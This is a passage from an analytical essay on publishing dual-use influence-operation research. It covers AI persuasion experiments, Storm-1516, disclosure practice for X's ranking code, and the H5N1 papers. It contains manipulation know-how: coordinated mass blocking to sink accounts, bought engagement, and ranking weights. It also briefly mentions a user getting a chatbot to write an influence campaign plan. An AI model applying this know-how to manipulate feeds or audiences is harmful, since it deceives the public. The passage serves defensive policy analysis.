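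Actors outside the middle range add little in this example. Ten state agencies, each able to cause 100 units of harm, add 20 units of expected harm if their chance of causing it rises from 95% to 97%. A thousand amateurs, each able to cause 5 units, add 5 if their chance rises from zero to 0.1%.

A developer can run the same calculation for a narrower release. If only the five security teams get the code, the defensive gain stays at 100. If there is a 5% chance that a copy leaks and reaches all forty firms, the expected added misuse falls from 240 to 12.

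Multiplying guesses can make them look more exact than they are. The estimates of misuse and defence also depend on each other, because a countermeasure that works reduces the harm attackers can do. Timing matters too, since an attacker may need a week to use something that a platform needs a year to counter. The estimates may also leave out actors nobody thought to include. The calculation is therefore more useful for finding which guess most needs evidence than for deciding a close case.

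### What attackers already have

The chance without a release depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. Much of the basic knowledge is public. DISARM, the catalogue that the Murcia team used to label its campaign steps, sorts the techniques of influence operations into planning, preparation, execution and assessment phases. It gives analysts a common vocabulary and has a companion list of countermeasures. Investigators also use it. For example, *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, which tests a method for tracing campaigns to their sponsors, applies DISARM to Russian activity about Ukraine.

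An attacker could use DISARM as a checklist, but it mostly names techniques, and knowing their names isn't enough to carry them out well. Experienced operators already know them. A paper that only sorts a campaign into DISARM steps therefore adds very little misuse. The Murcia team's ranking of campaign types adds more, because DISARM doesn't rank its techniques by how well they work.

Operators can also buy reach. Sellers offer followers, likes and comments in bulk, and some influencers with real audiences post for a fee. One buyer is Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that has spread fabricated stories in the West since 2023. Viginum, the French government unit that tracks foreign interference online, examined 77 of these stories. Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026) report in *State-sponsored agenda setting* that Viginum found the campaign relied mainly on paid influencers to amplify them, and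 did not find widespread use of bot networks. Other operators do run fake accounts in bulk. X took down a network of 200,000 accounts, which Jackson and Hendrix (2026) discuss in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* with two of the Clemson University researchers who study Storm-1516. There are few reliable figures on the size and prices of this market, so an estimate that relies on them should use a wide range.

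General chatbots can write the text for an influence operation. King's College London's *Weaponising AI* describes campaigns built on open models that operators run on their own machines, where no company can refuse a request or notice a pattern of misuse. It argues that low cost, automation and consistent personas let others do what only well-funded states could do before. Company-run chatbots vary in how often they refuse, as the experiments on conspiracy theories showed. In October 2026 a user got a chatbot to write a plan for an influence campaign.

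There is less evidence about what real operators gain from these models. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it began using AI. Afterwards, the site published more and covered a wider range of subjects, and people in a survey experiment found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

All this reduces the added misuse from some parts of a release much more than from others. A set of role-playing prompts for campaign agents would add less because chatbots can write similar prompts on request. Attackers would find it harder to buy a measurement of which signals affect a particular feed this month, parameter settings fitted to real audiences, or thousands of conversations scored by how much each one changed someone's mind.

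### How far AI can move people

The harm per use depends partly on how persuasive AI is. The strongest evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at several universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The paper reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, talked by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

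The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and most groups could prepare. One group was the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people. Another was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The AI models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, were instructed to persuade by providing information.

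| Human persuaders | Points moved, compared with the control group | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The lead over the coached debaters comes from a comparison within a single experiment, so it isn't exactly comparable with the other rows. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI by about 21 pence.

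Hackenburg and colleagues also tested the AI at roughly a debater's length and speed. It normally replied within a second, in messages averaging 294 words. When they limited its messages to about 55 words and made it wait about 92 seconds before replying, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The researchers attribute most of the AI's advantage to the number of checkable claims it made, about 37 per conversation at full speed and 12 when limited. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false. This explanation fits the averages well, but the number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies they made only four or five afterwards,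 yet they did as well as the limited AI with its 12.

The limited version is probably the better guide to a social media feed. People scroll past posts and seldom read 300-word replies, so a campaign there would lose much of the AI's advantage over a skilled writer. The campaign would still save money, because software that matches a champion debater can run all day for very little money.

Most of the effect also faded. In September 2026 the team contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the conversations on policy. Among the 2,782 who answered about those issues, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. They could not detect any remaining effect on donations either. An operator would also have to get people to talk. If, hypothetically, 1% of the strangers a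 campaign contacts hold a conversation like those in the study, the average shift among everyone contacted would be about 0.13 points on the day and 0.02 months later.

The study's public repository holds the analysis code, enough data to reproduce the results and 24 example conversations, and the appendix includes the AI's instructions word for word. Under its policy, the institute kept the remaining transcripts private because they often contain personal data and because someone could train a persuasive model on conversations scored by outcome. Costello and colleagues released their transcripts.

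The coaching experiment offers some evidence on how useful scored transcripts are. During eight hours of coaching, 43 debaters could see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They gained 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the material did little for people who were already skilled. The transcripts are likely to be more useful for training a model. King's College London counts persuasion-focused training among the strongest ways to make a model more persuasive. A firm that can train a model but can't pay for 19,000 conversations could use these transcripts but couldn't produce them itself, so the case for holding them back is much stronger than for the prompts.

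### What happens outside experiments

So far, nobody has found effects of this size in a real campaign. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that the newest models are more persuasive than expert humans in studies, but concludes that this advantage has not carried over to the real world. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks that is probably right but stresses how hard it is to know how persuasive current systems are. Earlier experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, with over 76,000 participants, 19 models and more than 700 political issues, also left the real-world effect uncertain.

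There are good reasons to expect a gap between experimental results and real-world effects. Hackenburg and colleagues note that paid participants gave the AI sustained attention that would be hard to get elsewhere, and that platforms can block or verify accounts. Messages also vary far more in reach than in persuasiveness, so distribution may matter more than the quality of the argument.

But having little evidence of an effect doesn't show that there is none, because covert operators don't publish their results and few outsiders can run a controlled comparison on a real campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations already use AI for two-way conversations with the public, but it is unknown whether those conversations change many minds. For now, a developer estimating the harm per use should treat the experimental figures as a high estimate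 for brief contacts on a feed. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but no one has tested this over months.

Persuasion may also be the wrong thing to measure. Warren, Linvill and Saucier of Clemson University point out that studies of foreign campaigns had found no change in votes or attitudes. They asked instead whether Storm-1516 changed what people talked about. Between July 2023 and December 2024, the campaign put out 11 false stories about luxury purchases, including a yacht and a Bugatti, by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife. The stories were useful for measuring this because they contained words that almost nobody had used about the couple before.

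For each story, the researchers counted the share of posts on X about Zelenskyy that contained the story's keywords. They tracked nine weeks, from four weeks before the story came out to four weeks after the week of release, which gave 99 observations. The model behind the comparison is simple:

share in a given week = the story's usual share + the change in that week + error

Before the stories appeared, the keywords were in less than 0.1% of these posts. In the first week the average rose to 7.5%, or about 39,000 posts at the average volume of 75,000 a day. A week later it was 1%. The stories also made up over 5% of Google searches about Zelenskyy in the first week, 2.5% in the second and just under 1% in the third.

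A keyword count also includes posts that debunk a story, so Warren and colleagues ran a broader check. A language model classified 40,000 posts by whether they accused Zelenskyy of corruption or implied it, leaving fact-checks out. The share that did so rose from 10% to about 17% in the week of a new story. In a sample that people also coded, 87% of the posts the model flagged were relevant, but it missed 42% of the relevant posts. The rise still suggests that the stories added to talk of corruption and did not just replace other accusations.

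With only 11 stories, unrelated news in the same weeks could distort the averages, though the first-week results held up under a statistical test meant for small samples. The share of posts also gives little information about who wrote them, because the total includes posts by influencers the campaign paid.

In the interview with Jackson and Hendrix, Linvill argues that changing the conversation can be as powerful as changing minds, because politicians may assume that people believe what they discuss. Warren and colleagues support this with earlier research on legislators who follow their supporters' concerns, but did not measure any effect on policy. Some stories do reach politicians, and Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that US Vice President JD Vance repeated one.

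The harm per use therefore has to include attention as well as belief. Storm-1516 got its results with invented stories and paid influencers, and there is no sign in the study that it needed especially persuasive text. A tool that predicts which story will spread, or which accounts would spread it, could help such a campaign more than a better argument would. Even a finding can help an operator. Warren and colleagues warn that exaggerating the impact of foreign campaigns may embolden the people behind them, and their own paper includes a first-week figure that a contractor could show to a client. If that figure were published without the fall to 1% in the second week, it would mislead the public and make the campaign look more successful than it was.

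### What defenders have done with published material

The defensive gain depends on someone using the material, and there is little evidence of such use. Researchers have used it most, training detectors on the archives of removed campaigns that Twitter once published and using DISARM to describe new operations. A team at the University of Southern California has built a system that predicts, days ahead, when a false rumour will spread from one platform to another. USC Information Sciences Institute's *What if we could see disinformation coming* describes a rumour that reached X, Truth Social and cable news before Donald Trump repeated it in a presidential debate watched by 67 million people, after which thirty-three bomb threats followed. The institute presents the system as something fact-checkers could use, but a platform acting on its warnings would be a further step.

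Platforms have sometimes done little about misinformation even when the public evidence was clear. *Too Little, Too Late* (2025) examined 500 tweets about the war in Ukraine that prominent fact-checkers had identified as misinformation, along with more than 540,000 retweets. Twitter took no action in most cases. Fact-checkers had already identified the falsehoods, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the inaction.

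Storm-1516 is a longer test of what exposure does to a campaign. The BBC and the Clemson researchers brought it to wide public attention, Microsoft's analysts named it, and Viginum published a detailed study of its methods. The campaign continued despite this exposure, and in September 2026 it was targeting Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, according to DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026). Exposure may still have made the campaign more expensive or less effective, but nobody can observe how it would have done without exposure.

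The number of defenders may be falling too. In his introduction to the Clemson interview, Jackson says the US government may have dismantled much of its capacity to monitor influence operations. A developer who counted a federal office among the defenders in 2023 may no longer be able to.

These cases probably understate how much platforms use published methods. Their security teams rarely explain which signals they use, partly because attackers would read the explanation, so a team could have adopted a method without anyone outside noticing. A developer can't confidently include this possibility in an estimate, but can ask security teams directly. If a team names the part of the release it needs and describes how it would use it, that is better evidence of the defensive gain than a general claim that publication helps defenders.

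Evidence about attackers is just as scarce. No published trial seems to have given would-be operators a research tool, withheld it from a similar group and compared the two groups' campaigns. Such a trial could run on a closed imitation network with volunteers, at no risk to a real audience. Until someone runs one, the change in attackers' chances will remain a matter of judgement, and it is one of the two inputs that could reverse the answer in the worked example.

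## Telling the platform first: what vulnerability disclosure offers

Publishing research about a weakness adds less misuse if someone fixes the weakness first. Computer security has followed this order for decades through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes after a delay. The delay is a compromise. Some finders used to publish at once so that users could protect themselves and the embarrassed company would hurry to fix the flaw, while many companies would have preferred that nobody publish at all.

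In influence research the company is usually a platform, and the flaw may be a ranking signal that a group of accounts can fake. X is the best test of whether the compromise still works in this field, because it has published ranking code several times and one weakness in that code is listed in the official registers of software flaws.

### From a private report to publication

*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) describes the process in detail. It comes from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has passed vulnerability reports between researchers and software companies since 1988.

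The finder sends the company a private report that names the affected product, explains what an attacker could do and gives enough detail to reproduce the problem. The company acknowledges the report, confirms the flaw, judges how serious it is and prepares a fix. Two voluntary international standards describe this process. ISO/IEC 29147, on vulnerability disclosure, covers how a company should receive reports, keep the finder informed and publish advice for users. ISO/IEC 30111 covers how the company should investigate and fix flaws.

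The finder also sets a date for publishing the flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software as well as Google's own, gives companies 90 days to release a fix. Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) calls this a "90+30" rule, because if a fix arrives before the deadline, the team waits 30 days after its release so that users can install it. Suppose Project Zero reports a flaw to Apple on 30 October 2026, so the deadline is 28 January 2027. If Apple releases a fix on 15 December, the team publishes the details on 14 January. If Apple releases nothing, the team publishes them on 28 January, though it can grant up to 14 extra days when a fix is nearly ready. When attackers are already using a flaw, the company gets seven days. The CERT Coordination Center usually publishes 45 days after the first report, whether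 or not a fix exists.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of early public notices. About a week after reporting a flaw, the team publishes the names of the company and product, the reporting date and the deadline. Willis (2025), who announced the trial, explained that a fix often goes to another company before it reaches users. For example, a chip maker may repair its driver, but phone makers may take months to include the repair in their own updates. The notice gives those companies early warning. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, it leaves out technical details and anything else that would help someone find the flaw. The trial was still running in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) listed reports made only days earlier.

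A finder can publish a description of the vulnerability at the deadline and release working attack code, which security researchers call a proof of concept, later or never. The code lets defenders check whether a fix works and whether their own systems are exposed, but it also lets people who couldn't have written the attack run it.

If the company doesn't answer, the finder can try another contact or ask an organisation such as the CERT Coordination Center to contact the company. The disclosure deadline still applies, so a company gains nothing by ignoring a report. Most companies do act. Schoen (2022), in *A Walk Through Project Zero Metrics*, counted 376 flaws that Project Zero, a well-known team at Google, had reported under its 90-day rule between 2019 and 2021. Companies fixed 351 and declined to fix 14, and the other 11 were still open. An unknown academic with a complaint about a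 feed should expect a lower rate of fixes.

### Do deadlines speed up repairs, and does publication bring attacks?

Research on software suggests that publicizing a flaw pressures companies to fix it faster. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that once a flaw was public, a company was about two and a half times as likely to release its fix at any given moment. For example, if a company had a 10% chance of releasing a fix in any given week, publication would raise that chance to about 25% and cut the average wait from ten weeks to four.

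The effect on attacks is more mixed. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, counted attacks on honeypots, which are computers set up as bait. When a company released a fix for a flaw that was not yet public, attacks jumped and then gradually declined, probably because the fix revealed the flaw to attackers. For flaws that were already public, a fix reduced attacks.

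Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared security flaws published immediately with flaws first reported through restricted channels. Immediate publication brought attacks sooner and spread them to more targets, but did not change the total volume of attacks. The effect was stronger when many other flaws came out at the same time and security staff had less attention for each one.

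Secrecy doesn't guarantee safety. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitraş searched data from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. These attacks lasted 312 days on average. But after disclosure, the volume of attacks on the same flaws grew by up to 100,000 times.

Much of the danger in software therefore falls between publication and when users install the fix. This period is very short for a platform, which can change its ranking for everyone at once. A researcher who reports a repairable ranking weakness therefore doesn't need to wait Project Zero's extra 30 days before publishing. But if the platform can't or won't fix the weakness, the danger continues indefinitely. These studies all concern software from before 2015, and nobody seems to have made a similar comparison for weaknesses in social media ranking.

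### X publishes its own weakness

Twitter, as X was then called, published much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. The most useful information for anyone who wanted to promote a post was in an accompanying text file, outside the main code, that listed the weight of each kind of reaction. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a social media research centre at New York University, drew attention to the file. A like counted as much as half a retweet, a reply as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered as much as 75 retweets.

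Twitter soon replaced the file containing those figures with one that gave a reply a weight of 13.5, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. The weights also applied to predicted reactions, so a real reply did not add 27 points to a post.

In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote that Twitter was the first major platform to publish such weights. He explained that it could not release the trained models without exposing users' private data, and that it withheld most of the code for detecting rule-breaking posts because manipulators might learn from it. He didn't consider the risk of people gaming the algorithm an argument against transparency, since a platform can detect manipulation and make its software harder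 to manipulate. But Twitter had just lost many of the engineers who could do that.

Users soon began discussing a problem with the negative signals in Twitter's recommendation code. On 3 April 2023, three days after the code's release, the flaw was numbered CVE-2023-29218 in the shared catalogue of security flaws. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, a group of accounts could lower a target's reputation score by unfollowing, muting, blocking and reporting the target together. The entry lists the method as exploited in March and April 2023. The code was public for only the last day of March, so some of the coordinated blocking may have begun before the release.

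There is no sign that anyone sent Twitter a private report first. The entry links to a public discussion on the code's web page and to posts on Twitter. In June the database added the company's reply that letting users block and report, and letting those actions affect ranking, was "a conscious design decision, rather than a security vulnerability". The entry is now labelled "disputed".

The registers were built for a different kind of problem than coordinated blocking. NVD rates the flaw's severity 7.5 out of 10, based on a complete loss of availability and no loss of integrity. That would suit an attack that crashes a server, but coordinated blocking leaves the site running and distorts what people see on it. GCVE's *CVE-2023-29218* (2023), a copy of the entry in a European database, includes both this rating and a US government assessment from February 2025 that marks exploitation as "none".

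Twitter's reply was reasonable but limited. Narayanan welcomed the heavy weight on negative feedback because it let people improve their own feeds by telling the software what they didn't want. A crowd can also use that feedback to reduce the reach of someone else's posts. Removing the signal would protect targets of coordinated blocking, but it would take a useful control away from everyone else.

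### Three more releases in 2026

In January 2026 X published new code for a model, related to the chatbot Grok, that predicts how each user will react to a post. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, counted 15 predicted reactions in the code, including blocks, mutes and reports, but found no weights and no trained model. X said it had left out the weights "for security reasons".

*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (Engadget, 2026) reports that researchers found X's release of its algorithm of little use. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said nobody could use it for auditing or oversight. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who builds simulations of social media at the University of Graz, had the code to run the algorithm but not the model the code needs. The release didn't help people hoping to game the feed either. Threads of advice on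 how to go viral spread within days, one with more than 350,000 views. Thickstun said their writers couldn't possibly have drawn those conclusions from the release.

The omission probably hurt auditors more than serious manipulators. A firm with thousands of accounts can learn by trial and error what lifts a post, while an auditor who respects the platform's terms may have to rely on what X publishes. Gregor Wiedemann, quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, noted that earlier versions of the code had directly shown a preference for Elon Musk's posts. Since the redesign, any such preference could be inside the trained model, where reading the code would not reveal it.

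An update in May didn't help. Roberg (2026) tried to analyse it in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile* and found that more than sixty named settings were missing, including the weights for likes and reports.

X then changed course. In July, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), Musk promised to publish all of the platform's code once staff had checked it for security flaws, and to let outsiders verify that the live system matches it. On 13 August the company released the weights. An X executive quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* said that outsiders could run the ranker themselves. If staff did finish the review first, X followed the same order as coordinated disclosure, checking its own product for flaws before publishing the details.

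*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists the new weights as 0.5 for a like and −234 for a report, and users almost immediately concluded, wrongly, that one report cancels 468 likes. The next day X added a note to the code explaining that each weight is multiplied by the predicted chance of that action, and that the chance of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than the chance of a like. Suppose a user has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.002% chance of reporting it (invented numbers). The possible like adds 0.025 to the score, and the possible report subtracts about 0.005, about a fifth as much.

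Antipov also describes limits on mass reporting. A negative reaction mostly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person who reacted, and it counts for ranking only if the post had appeared in that person's home feed. A group that follows a link from a chat and reports the post should therefore have much less influence. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned analysis of the code, mass reports could still have an effect through moderation or the model's training data. Even so, three years after the company declined to call coordinated reporting a flaw, its ranking software has a partial defence against it. It isn't clear whether the 2023 entry prompted that defence.

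The weights have kept changing since. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick tracked the weight on a user marking a post "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −55.72 around the end of November. The weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same months, so the penalty went from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times. A single published set of weights therefore helps an attacker only for a while. But X now publishes the changes too, and an attacker could read each release with the help of an AI model, as Mick does.

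X's record gives others reason for caution. Social Media Today points out that Musk promised regular updates in 2023 but the company didn't keep the code current. Mick also found that at least one switch controlling a new rule was missing from the public files, so outsiders could not tell whether the rule was live. Nobody seems to have measured whether manipulation on X rose after the 2023 or August 2026 release, so X's decision to publish the weights doesn't show that the earlier security concern was unfounded.

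### Where the comparison with software fails

Software companies sometimes decline to fix a flaw because they consider it a feature. This is likely to be common with ranking systems, because manipulators fake the same signals that the platform wants from honest users. Persuasion techniques can't be patched, because no software update will stop people from being impressed by a long list of confident claims.

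A platform can still reduce the harm. It can write detection rules that look for signs such as the same accounts repeatedly acting together. It can also add friction, small obstacles that make mass manipulation slower or more expensive, such as a limit on how many strangers a new account can message in an hour. When Hackenburg and colleagues forced their AI to write short messages and wait before replying, it lost its lead over coached debaters. Similar limits on suspicious accounts might weaken an automated campaign without the platform having to change anyone's mind. X has begun to label posts that fish for replies, and Mick reports that, according to X, these posts get no credit for the replies they are likely to receive.

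These fixes are partial, so a researcher has to ask how much each one reduces the harm before relying on it. In the invented simulator example, the release added 240 units of misuse and 100 of defence. A rule that halved the harm per use would cut the misuse to 120, which still exceeds the defensive gain. If that gain stayed the same, the rule would have to cut the harm by more than 58% for the release to do more good than harm. Detection rules also become less useful once manipulators can read them, so a paper can report that a platform now looks for coordinated accounts without publishing the level of similarity that triggers an investigation.

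A private report can still help when the fix is incomplete. In biology, researchers found that software could redesign toxins to get past the screening of DNA orders. Before publishing, they helped the companies improve that screening.

A way of faking engagement on one platform may also work on others, because most large feeds rank posts by predicted engagement. If a researcher published as soon as one platform had fixed the problem, manipulators would have instructions for the rest. Computer security has faced the same difficulty. In June 2017 Google researchers privately told several chip makers about Spectre, a weakness in modern processors. The companies planned a joint announcement for 9 January 2018, but outsiders noticed unusual changes to operating systems, and the news came out on 3 January. The secret had lasted seven months among companies that all wanted to keep it. Social media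 companies compete with one another, and some may have no working contact for reports of manipulation, so a researcher should plan for a leak.

Platforms may also prefer silence. Coordinated disclosure works partly because an unfixed flaw embarrasses the company, and customers can take their business elsewhere. But Twitter published its own ranking code and answered the criticism in a sentence. If a company can't be embarrassed, publishing on the deadline may hurt only the people manipulators target. Platforms have also taken action against outside auditors, so researchers have reason to get legal advice before sending a report. In the European Union, researchers can turn to regulators, because the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate.

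Finally, a platform's fix is hard to confirm. A security researcher can rerun attack code after an update to see whether it still works, but a feed differs between users and changes from week to week. If a test no longer lifts a post, the platform may have fixed the weakness, changed a ranking weight for another reason, or recognised the test accounts. Researchers testing a feed need to repeat the original test with new accounts, ideally on several days, before telling anyone that the problem is gone.

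### Extending flaw reports to AI systems

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting system for AI that would cover more than security flaws. It notes that a researcher who finds a harmful behaviour in a general-purpose AI model often has nowhere to report it. Company programmes that pay for flaw reports usually cover conventional security, so a report that a chatbot will write covert propaganda may fall outside them.

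Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard report form so that a company can reproduce a problem and judge its importance. They also wanted companies to accept reports on a broad range of flaws and to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test a system in good faith. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) had also asked for protection against account suspension, since a company can end a study that way without going to court. The 2025 paper also proposed a shared body to pass reports to every company affected, because many attack prompts work on several companies' models. A faked signal may likewise work on several feeds.

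Such protection would especially help influence researchers, who often need to ask a chatbot for propaganda or run fake accounts on a platform, both of which the terms of service may forbid. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office rejected a proposed copyright exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI. It reasoned that much of what hinders researchers comes from companies' control of their own services, which an exemption wouldn't change. Researchers therefore still need the companies to grant them access.

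Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. Anthropic has paid selected outsiders for attacks that reliably get past its models' safeguards against particular dangers. HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for other companies, published a safe-harbour text for AI research in 2026 that its customers can choose to adopt. The shared body for AI flaws does not seem to exist yet.

In an early example from social media, Twitter offered prizes in 2021 to people who could show how its image-cropping software caused harm. The winning entry showed that the software favoured faces that were slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned. Twitter had already decided to stop relying on the software, so it had little to lose from the contest, but it did invite outsiders to report a harm unrelated to security. A platform could run the same kind of contest for weaknesses in its ranking system.

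Reporting more weaknesses helps only if the platform has time to deal with them. An AI agent with a simulated feed could produce hundreds of possible ranking weaknesses in a week, most of which might not work on the real platform. A trust and safety team that received them all with a 90-day deadline would have to ignore some, and Mitra and Ransbotham's results suggest that attackers do better when defenders are busy. A researcher should therefore confirm each weakness on the live platform, group those with the same cause into one report, and send the most harmful first.

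### A timetable for a ranking weakness

Suppose an academic team finds that an easily faked signal raises posts in one platform's feed, and suspects that two other platforms have the same weakness. The 7-day and 90-day intervals in the timetable come from Project Zero's practice. The others are judgement calls that the team should adjust to the size of the risk.

| Day | What the team does | If a platform is silent or refuses |
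|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sends a private report to all three platforms with the evidence, possible partial fixes and the publication date | |
| 7 | Checks that each platform has acknowledged the report | Tries another contact, such as the elections team |
| 14 | Answers questions and helps each platform reproduce the result | Asks a regulator or a coordinating body to deliver the report |
| 30 | Asks whether the platform will fix the weakness, reduce it or leave it as an intended feature | Records the refusal or silence and keeps the date |
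| 60 | Repeats the test and sends each platform the draft paper | Asks someone outside the team what the draft gives an attacker |
| 90 | Publishes the finding, the method and the platforms' replies | Publishes the size of the effect and advice for users, but not the exact signal |
| 180 | Tests again and releases the remaining parts if the weakness has gone | Keeps the remaining parts back and sets a new date |

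If a repeated test shows that all three platforms have fixed the weakness, the team can publish two weeks later. If one platform has a fix scheduled for shortly after day 90, the team can give it a single 14-day extension. The team should leave out Project Zero's early public notice. A large software product has thousands of places to look for a flaw, but a notice about a feed's ranking would point to a handful of signals that manipulators could try one by one. The team can instead deposit a dated copy of the report with its university or a coordinating body, so it can later prove when it told the platforms.

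When a technique might work on several platforms, the team should send all of them the report on the same day, even if it has tested only one, because a company that hears first can fix its own feed and leave its competitors exposed. The report should state which platforms the team has tested and which it only suspects are vulnerable. If one platform doesn't respond, the team should still publish on schedule but leave out any detail that would still work on that platform. If the story leaks early, the team should publish a short warning with advice for users and hold back the method until the original date.

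If the team sees a real campaign using the weakness, it gives the platforms seven days instead of 90. After that, it publishes a warning that describes what the manipulation looks like, so that journalists and users can recognise it, but leaves out how to do it.

An election authority can't change a platform's feed, but it can watch for false claims about voting and prepare corrections. If a vote falls within 120 days of the team's report to the platforms, the team tells the authority on day 7, once the platforms have had a chance to respond, or immediately if a campaign is already using the weakness against that election. The authority needs to know which platforms are affected, what to look for and whom to call. It doesn't need the method, which a freedom-of-information request might later force it to release. Some governments run influence operations against their own citizens, so where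 the governing party controls the election authority, the team should go to an independent election observer instead.

The team should also avoid publishing in the 30 days before a vote, when a platform may not have time to react and each side may accuse the other of using the weakness. If the team reports on 1 March and the election is on 14 June, it informs the authority on 8 March. Day 90 is 30 May, which is within that period, so publication moves to 15 June unless someone is already using the weakness. The drawback of waiting is that people vote without knowing that the feed was open to manipulation. The team should write this rule into its first report on day 0, before it knows which candidate the delay would help.

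## Getting an outside review before publication: what dual-use biology offers

A platform that has received a private report can fix its feed, but it may prefer that the paper never appear, while the authors usually want to publish. Someone other than the platform and the authors should therefore review the draft before publication. Biologists have more experience with this kind of review than most researchers. They use the term "dual-use research of concern" for legitimate work whose results someone could misapply, with little or no modification, to threaten public health or security. Their best-known dispute over such work concerned two papers on bird flu.

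### Two papers on bird flu

By early 2012, H5N1 bird flu had killed roughly 60% of the nearly 600 people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011, two groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reported versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Ron Fouchier led one group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Kawaoka's group used a hybrid of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic virus. Fouchier described his results at a conference that September, and the groups submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

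The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to read the papers. In December the board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board had no power to enforce this. The editors replied that they would consider leaving out the details if the government arranged for responsible scientists to get them, but no such arrangement existed.

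In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work. The pause lasted about a year. In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, many of them flu researchers. The group favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, rather than publishing shortened versions at once. The delay would leave time to explain the work to the public and review laboratory safety.

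Both groups revised their papers. Fouchier made clear that, contrary to many press reports, the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died. The board met again at the end of March to review the new versions, and voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support Fouchier's. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his revised paper abroad, and granted it in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

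Those who wanted cuts argued that the worst outcome was a pandemic, which nobody could undo, and that the methods might help a hostile state or tempt a careless laboratory to repeat the experiments. They also doubted the promised benefit, because few countries examined flu samples fast enough to act on a list of dangerous mutations. Those who wanted full publication replied that countries with outbreaks needed to know which mutations to look for, and that other scientists had to be able to check the work. Many people had already heard the results or seen the drafts, and a skilled group might reconstruct the methods from a summary.

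The compromise failed mainly because there was no way to share the removed parts. Officials who tried to set up a system for sharing them found that export-control law exempts research meant for open publication but may cover details that go only to selected foreigners. They also worried that a freedom-of-information request could force the government to release its copy. Nobody had settled who would choose the recipients, and countries that supplied virus samples to other countries might have had to ask for results based on their own samples. By March, therefore, the board's only practical choices were to support publishing everything or suppressing a large part of it.

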